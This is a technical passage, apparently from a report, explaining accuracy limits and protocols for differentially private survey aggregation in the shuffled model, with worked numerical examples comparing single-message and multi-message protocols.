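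A rough argument shows how large p must be. Suppose Ana chose "too slow". A list from somebody who chose another reason looks like hers only if their device flips two bits, turning that reason off and "too slow" on, which has probability about p². To get a fixed number of such lists among n users, np² has to stay constant, so p must be of order 1/√n. Each position then collects about np false 1s, which is of order √n, and the random variation in that number is of order n^(1/4). The length of the menu doesn't matter, because each position has its own independent flips.

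Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Power of Multiple Anonymous Messages*, worked out what both encodings achieve in the shuffled model. They measured the largest error among all B counts. Up to logarithmic factors, the better of the two encodings has an error of

min(√B, n^(1/4)).

Randomised response is better when n is above B², and the list of bits when n is below it. Ghazi and colleagues also proved that no single-message protocol can do much better. Halving ε to make privacy stricter doubles the error of randomised response, which is proportional to 1/ε, but raises the error of the list of bits, which is proportional to 1/√ε, by only about 40%.

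The next table compares these rates with errors calculated for this report, assuming 100,000 users, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. For the bit list, the formula of Feldman and colleagues allows ε₀ = 5.7 with this many users, so each device flips each bit with a probability of about 5.5%.

| Options (B) | √B | n^(1/4) | Randomised response, error if everybody picks the same option | Bit list, error in any one count |
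|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 18 | 43 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 18 | too few users | 81 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 18 | too few users | 81 |

For ten options, randomised response is better by both measures. The estimate for a reason that 10% of users chose has an error of only 19. For 1,000 options, the formula for γ would require 203,000 random answers, twice the number of users, so it gives no guarantee. The numerical bound might make randomised response usable here, since 43 random answers per option would total 43,000. Neither the formula nor the numerical bound would make it usable for a million options.

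Based on the rates alone, the developer should switch from randomised response to the bit list at about √n options, or 316. With the constants included, the bit list has the lower worst-case error from about 30 options. If no single reason is very popular, randomised response remains better up to a larger number of options.

The figure of 81 applies to a single count. Among many counts, a few will be off by much more. The largest error is likely to be around 280 with 1,000 options, and around 400 with a million. A developer who searches a million possible complaints for the common ones will find some with no supporters that appear to have about 400.

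### Shorter messages for long menus

A bit list for a million options takes about 125 kilobytes per user, most of it zeros. *Improving Utility and Security of the Shuffler-based Differential Privacy* (2019) compares it with local hashing, which needs a far shorter message. Each device uses a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each option to one of a limited number of groups. The rule is generally different for each device. The device applies randomised response to the group that contains its user's answer, and sends the result together with the rule. An option's estimated count depends on how many of the reported groups include it.

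The paper also gives a formula for the best number of groups, which is 164 for 100,000 users. About a third of the devices then send a random group. For an option that few users chose, the error is about 37, less than half that of the bit list, whether the menu has a thousand options or a million. The advantage disappears for popular options, because about a third of the users who chose them send random groups. The error is about 79 for an option that 10% of users chose.

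Most shuffled protocols still build on these kinds of local randomizers, according to *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2026).

Adding options to a menu can also improve privacy, if the devices keep the same local guarantee ε₀. Randomised response then sends random answers more often, and these hide the true ones. *Growing Alphabets in Canonical Shuffle Experiments* (2026) credits Feldman and colleagues with the first proof of this, a bound on ε of order e^ε₀/√(kn) for k options. According to the exact shuffle index in *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy*, going from two options to ten at ε₀ = 1 divides the shuffled ε by about 1.8. But each message also reveals less about its sender, as the chance that it matches the user's real answer falls from 73% to 23%. Some randomisers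 don't benefit from more options. *Growing Alphabets* constructs some that have the same privacy after shuffling as a yes-or-no vote, however many different messages they can send.

### When does the one-message limit matter?

Shvets points out that a count of the respondents and an estimate for the population are different targets. The number of users needed depends heavily on which one the developer wants. The table below, also calculated for this report, gives the number of users needed for a standard deviation of 0.001. For an average, this is a thousandth of the distance between the lowest and highest score, and for a menu, 0.1 percentage points in an option's share. In these calculations, scores and ratings are evenly spread, the option has a 10% share, and ε and δ are as before, except that δ = 0 for the central and local models.

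| | Central, privacy error only | One shuffled message, privacy error only | Local, privacy error only | No privacy, sampling error | One shuffled message, both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider from 0 to 1 | 1,400 | 32,000 | 1.1 million | 83,000 | 97,000 |
| Five stars | 1,400 | 17,000 | 1.0 million | 125,000 | 127,000 |
| One of 10 options | 2,800 | 21,000 | 3.9 million | 90,000 | 94,000 |
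| One of 1,000 or more options (bit list) | 2,800 | 76,000 | 3.9 million | 90,000 | 143,000 |

The last two columns apply to a developer who wants to know what the whole user base thinks. Privacy raises the number of users needed by 2% to 4% for stars and short menus, about 17% for the slider, and nearly 60% for a long menu. In the central model, a trusted party would need fewer than a hundred more users than a survey without privacy.

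Privacy increases the number of respondents needed by a larger factor in small surveys, because they need as many random answers as large ones. Suppose the developer only wants to know, to within one percentage point, what share of respondents choose a particular reason from a list of ten. Without privacy, 900 respondents are enough if the true share is 10%. With the formula for γ, the developer needs about 3,900, and about half of them send a random reason. If 43 random answers per option are enough, the number falls below 2,000, still about twice as many as without privacy.

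If a developer needs the counts among the respondents themselves, there is no sampling error to mask the noise added for privacy. For example, the 100,000 respondents might be all of a product's customers, and the company might have promised to fix whichever of ten faults the most of them reported. If two faults each have about 10,000 reports, the difference between their estimated counts has an error of roughly 27, so a lead of 20 would be weak evidence that one fault had more reports. In the central model, the error would be 4.

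Measuring a rare answer takes many users, even when the developer cares only about the population. Suppose one user in a thousand has a complaint, and the developer wants to measure that share to within a tenth of its size. This takes about 100,000 respondents without privacy and about 107,000 in the central model. With one shuffled message per user, it takes about 200,000 if the complaint is on a menu of ten. On a menu of a million, it takes about 450,000 with local hashing and 1.6 million with the bit list.

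## Why does sending only one message limit accuracy?

With one shuffled message per user at ε = 1, the error grows like n^(1/6) for a sum of slider scores, and like √B or n^(1/4), whichever is smaller, for the counts on a menu. No randomizer can avoid this growth. The proofs all start from the fact that a single message must carry everything the device reveals to the developer about the user's answer. If a message is typical of one answer, users with other answers must occasionally send it too, which makes the totals less accurate.

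### What a private pile requires of each device

Suppose that n users all run the same randomizer R, that each sends one message, and that the shuffled messages are (ε, δ)-differentially private. Cheu and colleagues proved that R must then be (ε + ln n, δ)-differentially private before any shuffling.

Let x and x′ be two answers and Y any set of messages. We are most interested in sets whose messages are common from users with answer x′ and rare from users with answer x. Let p be the probability that R sends a message in Y when the answer is x, and p′ the probability when the answer is x′. Suppose everyone except Ana has answer x. We want to find the probability that at least one message in the pile falls in Y.

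1. If Ana also has answer x, the probability is at most np, since there are n messages and each falls in Y with probability p.
2. If Ana has answer x′, the probability is at least p′, since her own message falls in Y that often.
3. The pile is private, so p′ ≤ e^ε · np + δ = e^(ε + ln n) · p + δ.

The last line is the definition of (ε + ln n, δ)-differential privacy for R.

For 100,000 users and ε = 1, the guarantee on the device is 12.5, so a message can be about 272,000 times as likely under one answer as under another. This gives Ana almost no protection if somebody intercepts her message before it reaches the shuffler, but it still forces other users to send stray messages. If users with a certain complaint send a message indicating it half the time, each user without the complaint must send that message with probability at least 1/(2en), ignoring δ. Across all users, that averages at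 least 0.18 stray messages. This number is small, but the minimum applies separately to every answer that the messages can distinguish.

The theorem requires every device to run the same program. Suppose the developer publicly assigned 1,000 users to send coin flips and told everyone else to send their true votes. The shuffled messages would still be private as long as the 1,000 users kept their coin flips secret, but the other devices would add no protection of their own.

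Cheu and colleagues used the theorem to apply the local model's limits on accuracy to single-message shuffled protocols. A developer who receives unshuffled messages can shuffle them and run the same analysis, so every such protocol is also a local protocol with the same accuracy and a weak privacy guarantee. It therefore cannot be more accurate than the best local protocol with that guarantee.

### Without δ, shuffling gains nothing

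The ln n term disappears when δ = 0. Balcer and Cheu (2019) proved in *Separating Local & Shuffled Differential Privacy via Histograms* that every single-message shuffled protocol with δ = 0 has a local counterpart that gives the same privacy and needs the same number of users.

The case where all users send the same message suggests why, when δ = 0, each device must meet the privacy limit without help from the shuffler. Let y be any message, and suppose everyone except Ana has an answer that can produce it. With some tiny probability, all n users send y. If Ana's answer changes from x to x′, that probability changes by the same factor as the probability that Ana sends y. With δ = 0, differential privacy limits this factor to e^ε for every possible output, however unlikely. Since y could be any message, Ana's device must satisfy the limit on its own.

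In the one-bit protocol for 100,000 users, suppose the other 99,999 all liked the answer and the pile contains only ones. That pile is about 490 times as likely if Ana liked the answer as if she didn't. But its probability is around 10⁻⁸⁸, so any realistic δ allows for it. With δ = 0, the devices would need as much randomness as in the local model, and the error would rise from 14 votes to 303.

So δ has to be above zero, but it can be extremely small. At δ = 10⁻⁸⁰, the formula for γ gives an error of about 53 votes.

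### Why the proof fails for several messages

The first step of the proof by Cheu and colleagues relies on each shuffled message being one user's complete output. If each user sends two messages, the revealing information may be in the combination, and the developer cannot see which messages came from the same user.

A protocol for counting yes votes by Balcer and Cheu shows that the theorem itself is false in this case. Every message is a 1. A device sends one if its user voted yes, and independently sends another with probability

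1 − 50 · log(2/δ)/(ε²n),

which is 99.3% for 100,000 users at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Only a yes voter can ever send two messages, so anyone watching Ana's device would usually learn her vote. After shuffling, the developer has a heap of identical ones and learns only how many there are. About 725 devices leave out the extra message, and the randomness in that number hides Ana's vote.

Here the telling set is "two ones from the same device". A no voter never sends two ones, so p = 0, and the first step would give zero probability of finding such a pair in an all-no pile. But the pile contains many pairs of ones, because ones from different users also form pairs. Su and colleagues also restrict their information bounds to single messages, and they point to multi-message protocols in which a device splits an answer into shares and sends them separately.

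A much weaker limit survives when each user sends a small number ℓ of messages. Beimel, Haitner and colleagues (2020), in *On the Round Complexity of the Shuffle Model*, imagine drawing ℓ messages at random from the pile. The draw reveals little about Ana because the pile is private. Yet with probability at least 1/(en)^ℓ, it consists of exactly her ℓ messages. Her messages can therefore contain more information about her answer than the draw does, but only by a limited factor. If her answer is equally likely to be any of |X| possibilities, the information is at most of order

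(en)^ℓ · (ε² + (δ/ε) · log(ε|X|/δ)) + ℓ · log n.

This limit soon becomes too loose to be useful as users send more messages, especially since a yes-or-no vote contains only one bit. With 100,000 users, the chance of drawing exactly Ana's messages at random is 1 in 100,000 if each user sends one message, and about 1 in 20 billion if each sends two.

Beimel and colleagues apply the limit to a task in which all users hold the same very long string and the developer must recover it at least three times out of four. They prove that if the string is long enough, δ must be at least of order (en)^(−ℓ−1), where ℓ is the number of messages each user sends. Even for ℓ = 1, the string must be more than a trillion bits long for 100,000 users. The result matters to the theory because it rules out a negligible δ for any fixed number of messages, but answers on feedback forms are far shorter than it requires.

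### Sums of scores

To prove the n^(1/3) limit on the squared error for sliders, Balle and colleagues divide the scale from 0 to 1 into k equal intervals and assume that each user's score is the midpoint of a randomly chosen interval. The protocol itself doesn't have to use these intervals.

The developer can replace each message with the best guess of its sender's score and add up the guesses. When the scores are independent, no other way of estimating the sum from the messages has a smaller expected squared error. Replacing the messages does not weaken privacy, because it happens after the shuffling. It is therefore enough to study randomizers whose messages are numbers between 0 and 1. The squared error of the sum is then at least n times the average squared error of one message.

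Accuracy is best when each message falls in its sender's interval. A message outside that interval is off by at least half the interval's width, 1/(2k), which adds at least 1/(4k²) to the squared error.

Privacy requires some messages to leave. Suppose everyone except Ana has score a, and her score is either a or b. Consider the probability that no message lands in b's interval. If a user with score b almost always stays there, an empty interval is strong evidence that Ana's score is not b, unless it is also fairly unlikely when nobody has score b. From this, Balle and colleagues derive two options for the randomizer:

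- A message from a user with score b leaves b's interval with probability greater than e^(−ε)/2.
- A message from a user with any other score a lands in b's interval with probability at least (1/2 − δ)/n.

Under the first option, a substantial share of messages have a small error. Under the second, only a few messages go astray, but they come from all over the scale, and their errors are large. The randomizer can choose the cheaper option for each interval. Adding up the costs over all k intervals, and ignoring terms that hardly matter when k is large and δ small, gives a squared error of at least

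min( e^(−ε) · n/(8k²), k/96 ).

Every choice of k gives a valid limit. The second term is small when there are few intervals, and the first is small when there are many. At k = n^(1/3), both are of order n^(1/3), which matches the growth of the error in the protocol that Balle and colleagues designed.

The constants don't match nearly as well. For 100,000 users at ε = 1, the proof shows only that the error in the sum must be at least about 0.7, while the protocol's error bound is 37. With k = n^(1/3), the proven minimum doesn't exceed 1.4, the standard deviation of the central model's Laplace noise, until there are about 7 million users. The proof establishes how the error grows, but it doesn't rule out a much more accurate protocol for the number of users a developer is likely to have.

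For star ratings there can be only five intervals, so the term k/96 stays fixed however many users respond.

### Long menus

Ghazi and colleagues prove the min(n^(1/4), √B) limit for a menu of B options by starting from the theorem of Cheu and colleagues, so they need a limit on the accuracy of local protocols whose privacy guarantee is as weak as ε + ln n.

The known limits were unsuitable because those that covered weak guarantees assumed δ = 0. Cheu and colleagues had worked around this by converting each protocol into one with δ = 0, but the conversion made ε eight times as large. The limits shrink exponentially as ε grows, so with ε near ln n, a limit proportional to n^(−a) becomes proportional to n^(−8a), which is far too weak. Ghazi and colleagues instead proved a new limit that allows a positive δ.

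The proof considers a case where one option V, picked at random, is more popular than the rest. Each user holds V with probability α and otherwise holds an option chosen uniformly at random. Suppose there are n = 100,000 users and 50,000 options, and α = n^(−3/4). Then about 20 users hold V, and about two hold each other option. A protocol that estimated every count with an error well below αn = n^(1/4), or about 18, would therefore reveal V.

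Identifying V among B options takes log B bits of information. According to Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a developer with a quarter of those bits can identify V correctly only about a quarter of the time. The n users' messages are independent given V, so together they contain at most the sum of the information about V in each message. If each message contains at most log B/(4n) bits about V, the developer will usually fail. In the example, this limit is 0.000039 bits per message.

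The weak local guarantee does not keep every message below the limit, as randomised response shows. Suppose half of the devices send the true option and half send a random one. An option is then about 50,000 times as likely to be sent by a supporter's device as by anyone else's, well within the permitted factor of 272,000. But each message contains about 0.00014 bits of information about V, more than three times the limit, so no proof that uses only the privacy of the device can succeed.

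This randomizer, though, has a worst-case error of order √B, or about 224 votes. The proof only has to rule out protocols with an error below 18, so Ghazi and colleagues assume that the protocol has an error that small and derive a contradiction.

In rough outline, suppose everyone chooses the same option v. Some of their messages will look as if they came from users with random answers. If there are g such messages on average, their number varies by about √g, and the developer's count for v is uncertain by a similar amount. To keep the error near n^(1/4), g can be at most of order √n, or about 316 for 100,000 users, so the messages of v's supporters must hardly overlap with those of random users.

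Privacy, however, requires enough strays for every option. At 0.18 strays per option, 50,000 options need about 9,000 stray messages if each points to only one option. That many would make the protocol inaccurate, so each message has to point to many options at once. The bit list does this because random flips turn on thousands of positions in every list. But a message that points to thousands of options contains little information about any one of them.

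The proof makes this precise by counting how often messages can be much more likely from v's supporters than from random users. It uses the protocol's accuracy to show that such messages must be rare. Ghazi and colleagues remark that this is odd, because one obvious way to build an accurate protocol is to give each option a message that only its supporters are likely to send. The rarity of these messages limits the information in each message to order α⁴n · e^(ε + ln n), up to logarithmic factors. With α near n^(−3/4), this is about 1/n, too little for the developer to find V.

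That argument covers menus with more than about √n options. For shorter menus, the limit is √B. Ghazi and colleagues derive it by adding simulated users whose answers the analyzer already knows, which reduces the problem to the case of longer menus.

### Ways around the limits

The limit for sliders holds for scores spread evenly along the scale, which could easily occur in practice. The limit of √B for short menus is a worst case, which randomised response reaches only when a large share of users choose the same option. A developer can seldom rule this out in advance.

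The proofs also assume that users send their messages in a single round. Beimel and colleagues describe a two-round protocol for a task in which everybody holds the same long string, with one message per user in each round. In the first round, each device shortens its string to a hash and reports the hash publicly through a local-model protocol. If nearly all users seem to share one hash, the second round goes through the shuffler. Each device whose hash matches sends the full string with probability 1/2 and a blank otherwise. The developer can read the string from the shuffled messages but can't tell whether a particular user had it, because about half of the matching users sent blanks. This protocol works with a negligible δ, which the proofs rule out for a single round.

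Two rounds allow far more than this if users may send many messages. Beimel and colleagues proved that the shuffled model can then reproduce any central-model computation on a finite set of answers, as long as all users follow the protocol and fewer than half of them pool what they see. Their general construction has every user send a secret message to every other user in both rounds, which is about ten billion messages per round for 100,000 users.

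The limit for sliders also depends on ε. It contains the factor e^(−ε), so it weakens as privacy gets looser and stops growing with n once ε is around ln n. When privacy is very strict, one message is nearly enough, even with a simple protocol. Cheu and colleagues showed that for ε below 1/√n, a device can randomly round its user's score to 0 or 1 and send it through the one-bit protocol. With 100,000 users, this applies to ε below about 0.003. The rounding adds an error of at most 158 to the sum, while even a trusted party in the central model must add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of at least 447. The protocol's total error is then larger than the central model's only by a constant and a factor of √log(1/δ).

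## How many users does it take to find the most common of many complaints?

When each user picks only one option, the error of a single-message protocol stays near n^(1/4) however long the menu is. If users may tick every complaint that applies to them, the number of users needed can grow in proportion to the length of the list. The one-message limit raises the number of users needed more in this case than for votes, ratings or menus.

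In the selection problem, each of n users has any subset of B attributes, which in this case are the complaints that the user would tick. Let x_ij be 1 if user i ticks complaint j and 0 otherwise. The developer must name a complaint j* for which

Σᵢ x_ij* ≥ max_j Σᵢ x_ij − n/10.

If the most common complaint has 60,000 ticks from 100,000 users, any complaint with at least 50,000 is an acceptable answer. The protocol has to find one with high probability, whichever complaints the users tick. The allowed gap, here 10,000 ticks, is the number of users divided by 10. The 10 is arbitrary, and another constant above 1 would give the same rates of growth.

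### With a trusted party

In the central model, on the order of log B users are enough. The trusted party uses the exponential mechanism, which picks complaint j with probability proportional to e^(ε·c_j/2), where c_j is the number of users who ticked it. One user can change each count by at most one, so one user can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε.

A complaint that is n/10 ticks behind the leader is only e^(−εn/20) times as likely to be chosen as the leader. There are fewer than B such complaints, so the mechanism fails with probability at most B·e^(−εn/20). For 10,000 complaints at ε = 1, it succeeds 99% of the time with 276 users, and doubling the list adds only 14 more. A user who changes every tick changes all 10,000 counts, but the party publishes only the name of one complaint, never the counts.

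### With one message per user

The local model needs on the order of B·log B users, and that many is enough for a simple protocol. Each device picks one complaint at random and sends its number with a randomised yes-or-no vote on it. Each complaint then receives votes from about n/B users. A fixed number of votes would be enough to estimate one complaint's share to within a few percentage points, and the factor of log B keeps all B estimates accurate at once. The same protocol works with a shuffler, and each device can then add less noise.

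This looks wasteful, since with 10,000 complaints each device throws away 9,999 answers. A cleverer message might contain something about all of them.

Cheu and colleagues proved the first lower bound on the number of users a single-message shuffled protocol needs. They started with the known result that a local protocol with guarantee ε_L and δ = 0 needs at least on the order of B·log B/(e^ε_L − 1)² users. A single-message shuffled protocol always has a local guarantee of ε + ln n, and their conversion to δ = 0 multiplies this by eight. That makes e^ε_L of order n⁸ and the denominator of order n¹⁶. So n must be at least of order B·log B/n¹⁶, and n¹⁷ at least of order B·log B. Ignoring the logarithm, the number of users must grow at least as fast as B^(1/17).

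For 10,000 complaints, B^(1/17) is only 1.7, and it doesn't overtake log B until there are around 10³² complaints. The result still shows that the single-message model needs exponentially more users than the central model as the list grows. Even without the factor of eight, the same argument would give no more than about B^(1/3), which is 22 for 10,000 complaints.

Ghazi and colleagues raised the limit to order B. Their proof uses a case that ought to be easy. One complaint, picked at random, is on every user's list, and each user tosses a fair coin for each of the other complaints to decide whether to list it. The common complaint is then on all n lists, and the others are on about n/2 each.

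Suppose there are 10,000 users and ε = 1. Under the local guarantee, no message is more than about 27,000 times as likely to come from a user with one list as from a user with another, apart from the slack δ. If a message reveals exactly how its sender answered k of the complaints, only one random list in 2^k matches those answers, so a matching user is 2^k times as likely to send the message as a random user is. Since 2^k can't exceed 27,000, k is at most 14. A message could instead give vaguer hints about more complaints, but the level-1 inequality, a theorem about functions of yes-or-no variables, limits the total strength of those hints to order log n as well.

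The device cannot identify the most common complaint, so if its message covers 14 complaints out of 10,000, the most common one is among them only 14 times in 10,000. One message therefore carries only about (log n)/B of information about which complaint is most common. Earlier arguments gave an upper bound of about n²/B.

Identifying one complaint among B requires information of order log B, so n·(log n)/B must be at least of order log B. When n is smaller than B, log n is smaller than log B, so n must be at least of order B. The simple protocol that uses one random complaint per device is within a factor of log B of this limit.

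This proof relies only on the privacy of each device, unlike the proof by Ghazi and colleagues for long menus. But the theorem requires δ to be well below 1/(nB), which is 10⁻⁸ for 10,000 users and 10,000 complaints.

### With many messages per user

Cheu and colleagues also gave a protocol that needs only about √B users, up to logarithmic factors. Each device runs the one-bit protocol once for every complaint and labels each bit with the complaint's number, so a user sends B messages. The shuffler mixes all users' messages together. The developer then sorts the bits by label and computes a separate count for each complaint, using every user's answer.

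Because users send their answers separately, each answer only has to be masked by other people's answers to the same question. But Ana's answers still affect all B counts, so the developer has to divide the privacy budget ε among the counts.

Under the basic rule for adding up guarantees, each count would get only ε/B. A sharper rule, advanced composition, takes account of the independence of the noise in different counts. What an attacker learns from one count then partly cancels what the attacker learns from another. If each count has a guarantee of ε₀, all B together have a guarantee of

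ε₀ · √(2B · log(1/δ′)) + ε₀(e^ε₀ − 1)B,

where δ′ is an addition to the slack. The second term is small when ε₀ is small, so each count can have a budget of about ε/√B. The error of the one-bit protocol is proportional to 1/ε₀, and the error in each count is therefore of order √B/ε. Keeping this below n/10 takes a number of users of order √B/ε.

Users could also send more than one message each, but far fewer than B. In *On Distributed Differential Privacy and Counting Distinct Elements*, Chen, Ghazi and colleagues (2020) proved the first such limit for more than one message per user. They showed that with m messages per user, selection needs at least on the order of B/m users. The theorem about ε + ln n fails for several messages, so they compared a device's output with a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the user's answers. Any set of m messages is at most e^ε·(en)^m times as likely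 to come from Ana's device as from that distribution, again apart from δ. The logarithm of this factor is about m times as large as for one message. By the level-1 inequality, m messages can therefore carry about m times as much information about the common complaint.

With B possible complaints and m messages per user, the best protocol that Chen and colleagues describe needs about B/√m users. Each device reports on roughly m randomly chosen complaints, so n users give each complaint about nm/B votes. Splitting the privacy budget among m answers adds an error of order √m to each count, which the votes exceed once n is above B/√m. For 10,000 complaints and 100 messages per user, the protocol needs on the order of 1,000 users, while the lower limit is on the order of 100. Their results don't settle whether another protocol could work with a number in between.

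The B/m limit becomes useless as m approaches B. Cheu and Ullman (2020), in *The Limits of Pan Privacy and Shuffle Privacy for Learning and Estimation*, proved that selection needs at least on the order of √B users, no matter how many messages each sends. The protocol with one message per complaint is therefore nearly the best possible in their setting, and no protocol in that setting matches the exponential mechanism.

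The proof assumes that the protocol is robust, meaning that it keeps its privacy guarantee even if only a third of the expected users follow it. The rest may stay silent or send anything, since their messages cannot weaken the guarantee more than their silence would.

Cheu and Ullman use robustness to turn the protocol into a program that reads users' answers one at a time and adds their messages to a growing pile. The program starts with n/3 simulated users who answer at random, then adds n/3 real users and another n/3 simulated ones. After the first simulated users, the pile always contains messages from at least n/3 users, so it is private at every step and contains little information about which complaint is common. Replacing one real user with a random one changes the probability of any result by at most on the order of ε/√B. If the program can tell whether there is a common complaint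 at all, these probabilities must change substantially over the whole sequence of replacements, which requires on the order of √B/ε users.

The theorem covers only robust protocols that run in a single round. According to Cheu and Ullman, all the natural protocols known in 2020 were robust, and a developer would want robustness anyway, since nobody can be sure how many devices will reply. Chen and colleagues wrote in the same year that they knew of no task for which the shuffled model is provably weaker than the central model without assuming either robustness or a limit on messages. With two rounds, the construction of Beimel and colleagues can reproduce the exponential mechanism, provided that all users follow the protocol.

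### Ten thousand complaints

The number of users needed in practice is much larger than the rates alone suggest. For B = 10,000, the rates are about 10 users in the central model, 100 with many shuffled messages per user and 10,000 with one. The last column of the next table gives rough calculations of how many users particular protocols need to succeed 99% of the time, even if all the other complaints are only just too rare to be acceptable answers. These calculations use ε = 1, with δ = 10⁻⁶ for the shuffled model and δ = 0 elsewhere.

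| | Growth with B | Rate alone, B = 10,000 | Calculated for a protocol, B = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central model | log B | 9 | 280 |
| Shuffled, one message per complaint | √B | 100 | 28,000 |
| Shuffled, one message | at least B, at most B·log B | 10,000 to 92,000 | 13 million |
| Local model | B·log B | 92,000 | 53 million |

The estimate of 28,000 users assumes that the privacy losses from the 10,000 counts add up as they would with bell-shaped noise, which is nearly true for counts this large. About 80% of the bits are then coin flips. The same protocol would need about a million users with the constants in the proofs of Cheu and colleagues. Even with 28,000 users, the shuffler has to handle 280 million messages.

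The simple protocol, in which each device reports on one random complaint, needs 13 million users. About 11 million of them would be needed even without noise, because the developer needs about 1,100 votes on each of the 10,000 complaints to compare them reliably. Having each device put its answers to three or four complaints in one message might halve the total.

The proven minimum for one message is much lower, at about 600 users, using the constants in the proof by Ghazi and colleagues and δ = 10⁻⁹ to satisfy its conditions. Part of the gap arises because their proof uses a case where the common complaint leads by n/2 ticks instead of n/10. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how many users this list needs, but a more reliable guide to how that number grows. If the list doubles to 20,000 complaints, the proven minimum for one message roughly doubles, while the protocol with one message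 per complaint needs only about 1.4 times as many users.

These figures are based only on the respondents' ticks. To find a complaint that is common in the whole user base, the developer may need about 1,100 respondents because of sampling error alone, so 280 would not be enough even for a trusted party.

### Asking only for the main complaint

The developer needs far fewer users if each one names only the complaint that matters most. This turns the task into frequency estimation. The bit list then works with a single message, because the random flips only have to hide a change in two positions.

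With 10,000 complaints and the same tolerance of n/10, about 3,000 users are enough at ε = 1, by Feldman and colleagues' formula for the effect of shuffling. With a million complaints, about 3,500 are enough. Even the local model needs only about 18,000 users for 10,000 complaints, compared with 53 million when users tick all that apply. According to Cheu and colleagues, the number of users needed in the local model grows like log B for this kind of form, instead of B·log B.

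A tolerance of n/10 is only useful if one complaint is clearly the most common. When each user picks one complaint from a menu of 10,000, the most common may well get less than a tenth of the votes, and any answer would then satisfy the definition. If the top complaint has 3% of the votes and the next has 2%, the developer needs a tolerance of n/100. That takes about 45,000 users with one message each, still far fewer than 13 million.

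The narrower question can produce a different winner. Suppose 80% of users find the assistant too slow, but only 4% consider this their main complaint, while 15% name wrong dates. The developer will conclude that wrong dates are the biggest problem and will not learn how many users are bothered by speed. Similar complaints also split the vote. Users who dislike long answers may divide between "too wordy" and "repeats itself", although most of them would have ticked both, and a menu of 10,000 complaints is bound to contain many such pairs. The developer also cannot see which complaints occur together.

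A form that allows up to three ticks avoids some of these problems. Two users' lists can differ in at most six positions, however long the menu is, so the flips must hide more differences than with one choice but far fewer than with unlimited ticks. By the same calculation as before, about 12,000 users sending one message each would be enough to find a complaint whose count is within n/10 of the highest. A complaint that most users would rank fourth would still be missing from the results.

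## What do extra messages buy, and how few are enough?

A device that sends only one message must send either its user's answer or noise, so every random message that protects the other users replaces a real answer. Ghazi and colleagues call this a significant limitation. A device that may send several messages can put the answer in one and noise in the others, so no answers are lost. After shuffling, the developer can't tell the answers from the noise.

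*Frequency Estimation in the Shuffle Model with Almost a Single Message* (Luo, Wang and Yi, 2021) applies this to a menu of B reasons. Each device always sends its user's real reason and, with a small probability, also sends a random one. The developer counts the messages for each reason and subtracts the expected number of random ones. The proof requires an average of 32·log(2/δ)/ε² random messages per reason, which is 464 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. With ten reasons and 100,000 users, about one user in 22 sends a second message.

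Each count then has an error of about 22, no matter how popular the reason is. With exactly one message per user, the error was 14 for a reason nobody chose and 43 for one everybody chose. The new protocol does worse on unpopular reasons only because its formula has a larger constant. Luo and colleagues also search numerically for the smallest safe amount of noise, which cuts the number of noise messages by 70% to 90%.

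Extra messages help more when the menu is longer. With 1,000 reasons on the menu, the single-message formula required more random answers than there were users. In the new protocol, each device can send an average of 4.6 random messages along with the real one, and the error stays at 22.

### Sums from hundreds of one-bit messages

In Cheu and colleagues' protocol for adding up slider scores, each device writes its user's score as m separate bits. With m = 10, a score of 0.7 becomes seven ones and three zeros. If the score falls between two levels, the device sets one bit at random so that the bits match the score on average. It then puts every bit through the one-bit protocol for votes. The developer adds up all the bits, corrects for the coin flips and divides by m.

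Cheu and colleagues choose m of order ε√n, or about 316 for 100,000 users at ε = 1. With m this large, rounding adds at most n/(4m²), or about 1/4, to the squared error of the sum. Each of the m bit counts needs more noise than a single vote would, of order √m/ε, because Ana's score can affect all m of her bits. The noise in different counts is independent and partly cancels, so the total number of ones has an error of order m/ε. Dividing by m gives an error of order 1/ε in the sum, apart from logarithmic factors.

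For 100,000 users, the error is about 4 if the noise is roughly bell-shaped, compared with an error bound of 37 for the single-message protocol. However, the shuffler now has to handle almost 32 million messages.

### Two or three messages

*Private Summation in the Multi-Message Shuffle Model* (Balle, Bell and colleagues, 2020) presents two protocols that send far fewer messages. The first splits a score into digits. Suppose the score is 0.2342 and the first message can be any whole number from 0 to 10. The first message is 2, for 0.2, which leaves 0.0342. The second message gives this remainder in thousandths, rounded at random to 34 or 35. Before sending each message, the device applies randomised response to it, using a separate share of the privacy budget.

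With m messages and a fixed ε, the squared error grows like n^(1/3^m), so the error grows like n^(1/6) for one message, n^(1/18) for two and n^(1/54) for three. For 100,000 users, these terms equal 6.8, 1.9 and 1.2. The real improvement is smaller because each message gets only part of the privacy budget.

### Splitting a score into random shares

The second protocol uses split-and-mix, which Ishai and co-authors published in 2006, before the shuffled model of differential privacy existed. Each device splits its user's number into random shares that add up to it, and sends each share as a separate message.

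Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have scores of 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. All arithmetic is modulo 10, so we keep only the last digit of each sum. Each device picks two shares at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its user's score.

| | Score | Shares | Sum of the shares | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 7, 8, 8 | 23 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 2, 5, 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Chloe | 2 | 9, 0, 3 | 12 | 2 |

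The developer receives the shares in random order, for example 5, 8, 0, 9, 2, 7, 3, 8, 4. They add up to 46. The three scores can't add up to more than 9, so the total score is the last digit, 6. The same nine numbers would also fit scores of 0, 3 and 3, because 3 + 8 + 9 = 20, 0 + 5 + 8 = 13 and 2 + 4 + 7 = 13.

With so few shares, some combinations of scores fit the pile in more ways than others, and the pile reveals a little more than the total. This leak shrinks as the number of users or shares grows. Balle and colleagues measure it by a security parameter σ: if two sets of scores have the same total, an observer's chance of any given conclusion differs between them by at most 2^(−σ). For n users and arithmetic modulo q, they proved that it is enough for each user to send

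m = (2σ + log₂ q) / (log₂ n − log₂ e) + 2

shares, rounded up. The number of users is in the denominator, so a larger crowd needs fewer shares per person. For 64-bit numbers and σ = 80, a thousand users must send 29 messages each, but a million users only 15. Ghazi and co-authors independently found the same rate of growth, but the constants in their proof would require 765 messages in the second case.

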